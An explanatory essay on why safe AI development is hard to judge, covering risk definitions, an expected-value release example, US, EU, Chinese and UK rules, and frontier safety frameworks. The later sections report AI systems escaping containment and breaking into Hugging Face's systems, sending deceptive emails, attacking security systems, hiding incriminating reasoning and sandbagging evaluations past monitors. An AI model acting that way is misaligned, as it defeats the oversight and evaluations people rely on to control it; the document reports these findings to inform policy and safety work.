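# Why there is little consensus on safe and responsible AI development, and why its risks and benefits are hard to weigh

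## What a judgment of responsible AI development involves

Responsible AI development means building and releasing artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a way that keeps their risks acceptable in view of their benefits. This aim is easy to endorse, but governments, companies and researchers disagree about what it requires of a particular developer with a particular system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, who differ on how fast AI will improve, how severe its risks may become and whether present safeguards will be adequate. They agree that current risk management is improving but insufficient.

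Responsible AI development is hard to judge partly because the same abilities are often both useful and dangerous. A system that writes working software can also write malicious software, and one that summarises scientific papers might help somebody plan an attack. A developer cannot simply remove the risk and keep the benefit, so somebody has to weigh the two.

### Frontier models and the decisions about them

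An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Most of today's models learn to do this from large amounts of data. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and a frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time.

Nobody has found a sharper definition that everyone accepts. Before the first international summit on AI safety, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) pointed out in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was "frontier". They also considered the frontier a poor target for regulation because it moves.

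Legislators still have to decide which AI models a law covers, and California did so by computing power. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a September 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the target more loosely, as the largest and most powerful AI systems. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 stayed under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform*, a post by backslashN (2026) on the forum LessWrong, adds that this operation count includes the later stages of training. A model can therefore be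 at the frontier in the ordinary sense without meeting California's definition. From 2027, the law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update that definition.

The developer of such a model must first decide whether to train it. Training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The developer must then decide whether to use the model internally, for instance to write its own software, and whether to release it to some people, such as selected customers, or to everyone. Users usually reach a released model through a website or programming interface, while the model stays on the developer's computers. Finally, the developer must decide whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that largely determine how it behaves, so that anybody can download and run a copy.

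Each step widens access and reduces what the developer can undo. While the developer keeps the model on its own machines, it can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them, and other people can strip out the safeguards more easily. Publication also gives researchers and organisations with little money a model they can study and adapt.

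Decisions about internal use are the hardest of these for outsiders to judge. The literature review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that far less is known about how they decide to do this than about how they decide on public releases. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had not released. The model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's own researchers, against 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) could only list possible reasons for holding it back: the model might be highly specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers.

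### Risk and expected value

In this field, risk usually means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, measured in deaths, injuries, money or some other unit. Ziosi and colleagues explain that standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company that might miss a launch date therefore faces a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51. The safety definition is more useful here because it keeps harms and benefits separate until someone deliberately compares them.

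The usual way to compare risks and benefits is by expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a factory has a 2% chance each year of a fire that would cost $5 million. Its expected loss is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000 a year. A sprinkler system would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $25,000 a year. If the system costs $50,000 a year, it is worth having because it prevents $75,000 a year in expected losses.

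Expected value doesn't show whether a loss is recoverable, though. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion also has an expected loss of $100,000, yet the factory's owner might recover from the fire but not from the larger loss. Reasonable people disagree about whether that difference should matter.

### The stages of risk management

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk through a staged process instead of starting with a calculation. Ziosi and colleagues divide this process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Their example of AI-assisted ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can illustrate how the stages fit together.

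In planning, the developer decides what the model is for, who might use it, and what rule will determine whether a risk is acceptable, known as a risk acceptance criterion. In identification, the developer looks for ways the model could cause harm. For example, a moderately resourced criminal group might use it to collect email addresses, write malicious code and compose convincing messages to small businesses. In analysis, the developer estimates the likelihood and severity of this scenario by considering how much time and expertise the model would save the criminals at each step, how many more attacks would succeed, and how much more money the victims would lose.

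Evaluation compares the result with the criterion from the planning stage. If the risk is too high, the developer reduces it, a step called mitigation, and then analyses and evaluates it again. Safety engineers prefer to change the design itself, because guards can fail and users can ignore instructions. For an AI model, changing the design might mean removing dangerous material from the training data, while a guard might be a filter that blocks certain requests.

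A developer needs to set its criterion for acceptable risk before it sees the analysis, because otherwise it can always set the criterion just above the estimated risk. Even then, the process is hard to apply to frontier AI, since nobody can list in advance all the uses of a system that will attempt almost any task. Most developers also evaluate their systems against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a halt, instead of directly estimating the likelihood and severity of harm.

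### Principles, commitments, standards and laws

A claim that a developer "must" do something can rest on a principle, a voluntary commitment, a technical standard or a law. A principle is a general statement of what to aim for. For example, "reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable" leaves open what is practicable. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company chooses to make. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on the risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of capability. A technical standard, such as ISO 31000, sets out an expert body's definitions or procedures, and it binds nobody until a contract or a law refers to it. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and the state can punish a breach.

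In practice, voluntary commitments and legal requirements overlap. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help them comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. According to the preamble of California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA carries, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into public accountability, much as Davies and Birtwistle had urged in 2023.

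The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each company set its own thresholds, so two developers can both comply while taking quite different amounts of risk. Evidence that a company obeyed the law or kept its promises therefore does not establish that it acted responsibly.

### Disagreements about facts, values and words

People who reach opposite conclusions about an AI release may disagree about facts, values or the meanings of words. Each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy, so it helps to identify which kind it is before arguing.

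A disagreement about facts concerns how the world is or will be, and evidence could in principle settle it. One example comes from the debate on pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan shares the aim but doubts that the measure is enough. Pretraining loss does not measure what models learn in the second stage of training, which includes solving science problems and writing code. Research could show how closely loss tracks the abilities that matter.

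Disagreements about values, meaning what matters and how much, would remain even with better measurements. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may impose useless or even harmful rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Two officials with the same forecasts can still disagree about which mistake is worse.

People can easily miss that they disagree about what a word means, because they seem to be discussing the same thing. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use across society, such as disruption of the labour market. The EU AI Act uses the same term for large-scale harm linked to the most capable models. SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Someone who reserves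 "catastrophic" for the collapse of civilisation will think that threshold is far too low, even if they agree with everyone else about the facts.

A definition can also decide who has to do what, so choosing one can involve a value judgment. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to specify which work a limit on AI development should restrict. They concede that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies escape the limit by relabelling what they do.

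Most real disputes mix all three. If someone claims that a model is "not safe enough to release", for example, Davies and Birtwistle would ask "safety for whom, and from what?" They count accidents and misuse as safety matters, but also poor labour conditions in the supply chain and the concentration of economic power. Once the parties agree on which harms count, they can argue about how likely those harms are, which is a question of fact, and about how much safety is "enough", which is a question of values.

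### A hypothetical release decision

A hypothetical case shows where each disagreement arises. A company has finished a frontier AI model and can release it to the public now or after six more months of testing. The numbers below are invented.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Benefit of the model to society | $20 billion a year |
| Benefit given up by waiting six months | $10 billion |
| Deaths in the feared catastrophe | 100,000 |
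| Value of preventing one death | $10 million |
| Total harm of the catastrophe | $1 trillion, or $1,000 billion |

The $10 million is close to the figure US regulators use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save.

Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe if the company releases now, and *q* the chance if it tests first. The difference, *p* − *q*, is the avertable risk: the chance of a catastrophe that the extra testing would have prevented. Testing prevents an expected harm of (*p* − *q*) × $1,000 billion, and it costs $10 billion in lost benefit. The two are equal when

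(*p* − *q*) × 1,000 = 10, so *p* − *q* = 10 / 1,000 = 1%.

This 1% is the break-even probability. Waiting has a higher expected value than releasing now only if six months of testing would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the testing would reduce the danger, which may be quite different from how large the danger is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% if the company releases now. If testing would reduce it to 1.5%, waiting prevents $15 billion of expected harm and is worth the $10 billion it costs. If testing would reduce it only to 2.5%, waiting prevents $5 billion and is not worth the cost. With a 0.6% chance of catastrophe, immediate release is the better choice by this calculation even if testing would remove the danger entirely, because waiting would prevent only $6 billion of expected harm. That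 result can be uncomfortable, since a 0.6% chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to 600 expected deaths.

The calculation also compares only two options, releasing the model now and releasing it in six months. If the chance of harm is 20% and testing would not change it, waiting achieves nothing, so releasing now is the better of the two. But the expected harm is $200 billion, equal to ten years of the model's benefits, so the sensible choice may be not to release the model at all.

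Every number in the case is open to challenge: the benefit, the cost of delay, the death toll, the price put on a life and, above all, *p* and *q*. So are the choice of alternatives and the rule that the option with the higher expected value should be chosen. Each is discussed below.

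## What governments require of AI developers

Whether the company in the hypothetical case is allowed to release its model now, without six more months of testing, depends on where it offers the model and on facts about the company that have little to do with the danger. Suppose the company is based in California, earns $6 billion a year, has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years and used 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model. It wants to offer the model worldwide in December 2026. The feared catastrophe would still kill 100,000 people.

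### State laws in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the company is large enough to fall under all of it. The company must publish a safety framework and, when it releases the new model, a report with the model's intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and it may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

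The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material" and meets the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

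This definition sets a minimum severity for the harm but no minimum probability. A 0.6% chance of 100,000 deaths might be "material", as might a 20% chance, and the law doesn't state how high the chance must be before the company should wait. The definition also excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. A thousand frauds of $10 million each would cost $10 billion, but none alone would reach the threshold.

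California can fine the company up to $1 million per violation if it publishes no framework, makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework. The company earns that much in about an hour and a half. The law does not require an independent audit or let the state forbid a release for being too risky.

Legislators have tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the first version of its RAISE Act in 2025, then dropped it when it amended the law to resemble the one California had enacted. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared American and foreign rules up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that across the states, the most demanding proposals failed, and the more modest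 ones that became law match what companies already do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, treats these audits as the main feature that sets the Illinois law apart. Only California's law is in force now. If a company waits six months to release its model, all three laws will be in force, but the audit requirement will not yet apply.

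### Voluntary federal arrangements

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

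1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including their cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

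The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law.

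The accord may not change much in the meantime. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that such controls sometimes fail. One of OpenAI's models bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The hypothetical company could follow all four layers and release its model today, because the layers concern whether its controls work, not how much risk may remain.

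A separate arrangement, which originated in an executive order of 2 June 2026, lets the government examine some models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the order set up a pre-release review window and classified tests run by the National Security Agency, and calls the order voluntary in form. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for a model.

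The leading companies agreed to the details in August, but the administration decided not to publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives a partial account based on people familiar with the talks. Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but nobody had clearly defined those two conditions.

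If this review delayed the hypothetical release by 30 days, society would give up about $1.6 billion of the model's $20 billion annual benefit. The review would be worth having if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than about 0.16 percentage points, compared with one point for six months of testing. But outsiders can't judge whether it would lower the risk that much, because they don't know what the reviewers test for or what result would worry them.

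Critics also doubt that the review is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says it is in effect a licensing regime that Congress has not explicitly authorised. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan much the same. In September both organisations signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to publish the arrangement. The signatories accept that some parts may have to stay secret, but they argue that rules known only to the largest companies disadvantage smaller developers and leave the public unable to hold the government to account.

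### Competing bills in Congress

In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House (2026) urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, follows only the first recommendation. It would override the frontier provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it would also appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with power to make rules. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*).

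The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a developer's size. The hypothetical company would be in the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would have to publish a framework and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. It would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough.

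Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This unusual standard is close to an expected-value calculation.

The definition does not specify the period over which to count a model's benefits, so the verifier could conclude either that they outweigh the expected harm or that they do not. In the hypothetical case, if immediate release carries a 3% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $30 billion. That is more than the model's benefits over one year ($20 billion) but less than its benefits over two ($40 billion).

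The test also compares the model's benefits with its risks, but the company is choosing between releasing now and releasing after six more months of testing. If the testing would halve the 3% chance, waiting would be the better option, because it would prevent $15 billion of expected harm at a cost of $10 billion. Yet the model would pass the bill's test without the extra testing, because its benefits over five years would be $100 billion and its expected harm $30 billion.

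The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. Defying an order could cost the company $10 million per violation per day. Most other violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

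Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. This power would apparently not cover a chemical attack, even one that caused 100,000 deaths. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

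The draft angered many safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome assessment. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. In the hypothetical case, it would therefore explicitly consider the $10 billion of delayed benefits, but would consider the $15 billion of expected harm prevented only through the department's proof that the danger existed.

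Making the government go to court has some merit, because an administration that can halt a product on its own authority can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. He also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. His more serious complaint may be that the draft would override state laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set its own standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to rewrite part of the draft.

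Three members of the House released an outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats will probably control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

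### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The hypothetical model exceeds both thresholds, but the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have these duties in the EU and none under SB 53.

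The company would have to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these requirements. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

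Under the code, a company sets its risk acceptance criteria in advance, leaves a margin for error and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Before release, it gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

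This comes closer than any American law in force to requiring companies to hold back a dangerous model. But each company still chooses its own criteria, and it can base them on what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a weapon, instead of on probabilities. It might therefore follow the code without estimating whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.6% or 3%. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

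The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical company, 3% is $180 million. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the market.

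Technical standards are the Act's weak point. Companies can rely on the code until European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard. Anyone who followed that standard would be presumed to comply with the Act. These bodies were late with the standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposed delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

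### China and the United Kingdom

China's main binding rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. If a service breaks the rules, the authorities can order the provider to stop offering it, or block it if it is foreign. The measures do not cover research or internal use that doesn't reach the public, whereas SB 53 requires reports on internal use.

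China also sets a numerical pass mark, which the American and European rules lack. Technical requirements from the national cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 listed 31 kinds of unsafe content, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and errors in medical advice. They required at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers to contain none of it. This measures how a model answers questions and has little bearing on the chance of 100,000 deaths, since a model that gave one catastrophic answer in a thousand would easily pass.

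Chinese guidance has moved closer to Western concerns. The AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is not binding.

The United Kingdom has no statute aimed at frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. Nolan reports that in its July 2026 evaluations, two leading models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute can warn a developer and the public about a model, but it cannot stop the model's release.

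### International declarations and the United Nations

International agreements have added no binding limits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and said developers had a particular responsibility to test their systems. In Seoul in May 2024, the EU and 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China did not join that statement, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds.

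China signed the Paris statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, recalled that Vice President Vance had used the Paris meeting to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", and he took the same position himself (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) refers to "the rejection of global governance".

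The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, observes that the declaration's emphasis on voluntary, industry-led measures fits the US administration's position and departs from the focus on safety at Bletchley. The G20 countries, including China and Russia, later endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which encourage governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new agencies. Governments have therefore found it easier to agree partly because their agreements require less of developers.

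The UN has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to bring its member states together. The United States opposed the experts' appointment. Neither body can inspect a model, license it or fine its developer. The UN Security Council could in principle impose binding rules, but the United States and China can each veto them.

### How the rules compare

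| | Who is covered | What must be assessed | Who checks | What can be forbidden | Largest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Capabilities, alignment and controls | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Nothing | None |
| California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, by thresholds the company sets | State officials; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No release on grounds of risk alone | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million for a first violation in New York |
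| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger ones | Catastrophic risk, and whether benefits outweigh it | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Development, release or use, if the risk is imminent | $10 million per violation per day, and criminal charges |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risk | AI Office, usually with outside evaluators under the code | Access to the model in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
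| China | Public generative AI services | Mainly content and data security | Cyberspace Administration | Offering the service | Suspension of the service and fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom | Companies that agree to testing | Agreed with the company | AI Security Institute | Nothing under an AI-specific law | None under an AI-specific law |

### Whether the rules are converging

Some observers see a common model emerging, in which a developer publishes a framework, reports incidents and submits to audits. The CSIS comparison lists "convergence" as its first finding, and there is good evidence for it. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both use California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The European code and SB 53 both require a framework, so the hypothetical company could write one document that met most of both requirements. Even the White House Accord, which its supporters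 present as an alternative to regulation, includes an outside auditor.

Requirements with the same name can impose different duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the annual auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier would check whether the framework was adequate. If the framework allowed a 3% chance of catastrophe, the auditor would have to pass a model with that risk. Rules on incident reports also differ, as California allows 15 days to file one and New York allows 72 hours. These reports can improve later decisions, but the first report of a deadly catastrophe comes after people have died.

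Government requirements therefore converge mostly on paperwork. They do not converge on how much risk is acceptable or who can stop a release that exceeds it, which are the questions that would settle the hypothetical case. China and the United Kingdom fit this pattern less well, since China requires registration of public services and the United Kingdom relies on agreed tests.

### Why the rules differ

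Governments are trying to prevent partly different harms. California's SB 53 sets thresholds for casualties and property damage from a single event. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no numerical threshold for harm and extends to fundamental rights and "society as a whole", so it can include harm that spreads slowly through many uses. China's binding rules give political stability a central place. A model that helped to manipulate an election without injuring anyone could count as a systemic risk in Europe and a content violation in China, and fall outside SB 53.

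A government's legal tradition shapes how it regulates AI. The EU treats AI largely as it treats machinery or medical devices. The maker must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and regulators can pull it from the market. American states have preferred to require disclosure, then penalize companies that mislead the public or break their own rules. China often requires registration, which lets officials demand changes before a service reaches many people. These traditions also affect what each side considers excessive. Many American lawyers see a court hearing before the government can block a model as a normal safeguard, while the draft's critics see it as a dangerous delay.

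Industrial interests also matter, though they do not always favour the same policy. Companies gain from rules that match what they already do, and the largest can afford audits that might burden a smaller competitor. Anthropic has supported regulation for years, yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, believes its draft shows that the company is more afraid of rules being enforced against it than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. Europe has fewer frontier developers, but in 2023 France, Germany and Italy still resisted binding duties for general-purpose models, partly to protect their own start-ups.

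Rivalry with China leads American policy to favour speed. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the June order because he did not want to endanger the country's lead. The order he later signed led to a review that apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan notes that this would exempt the releases that most worry the US government, which come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

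## What AI companies require of themselves

California and the European Union leave developers to set their own limits on risk, so whether the hypothetical company can release its model now depends largely on its frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None comes from a company in mainland China.

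### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework begins with a short list of risk areas. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an area only if AI could plausibly cause severe harm there, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the dangerous ability. The harm must be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

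The company then sets capability thresholds in each area. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing means, for example by enabling someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new means of causing severe harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

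To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers try to draw out as much of its ability as a determined attacker could. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available tools. It runs automated tests first, and experts investigate further if the results are worrying or unclear. OpenAI treats even the best result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to improve a finished model's performance.

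A model that crosses a threshold requires safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft of its weights. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

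Capability thresholds are popular because a company can test what a model does but can't easily test how likely a catastrophe is. But capability is only part of the risk. A model that could help a poisoner is more dangerous if anyone can download its weights than if the company checks its customers' identities. The frameworks leave the rest of the risk assessment mostly to judgment.

### One threshold from test to release

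OpenAI's Astra is a good example because it was the first model the company rated Critical, and OpenAI published an account of each stage. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

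On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so they built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and took full control of a hardened operating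 system from an ordinary user's account.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. This took some interpretation, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published trials describe one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that the evidence fell short.

Testers then checked whether the safeguards were good enough by trying to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, though separate filters might catch some of those. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task, as its agents had done when they broke into Hugging Face. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

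OpenAI added automated monitors that can stop a suspicious task. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI responds that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol when nobody tells it to.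 That is reassuring about Astra, but its ability to underperform undetected makes a low score from a later model harder to trust.

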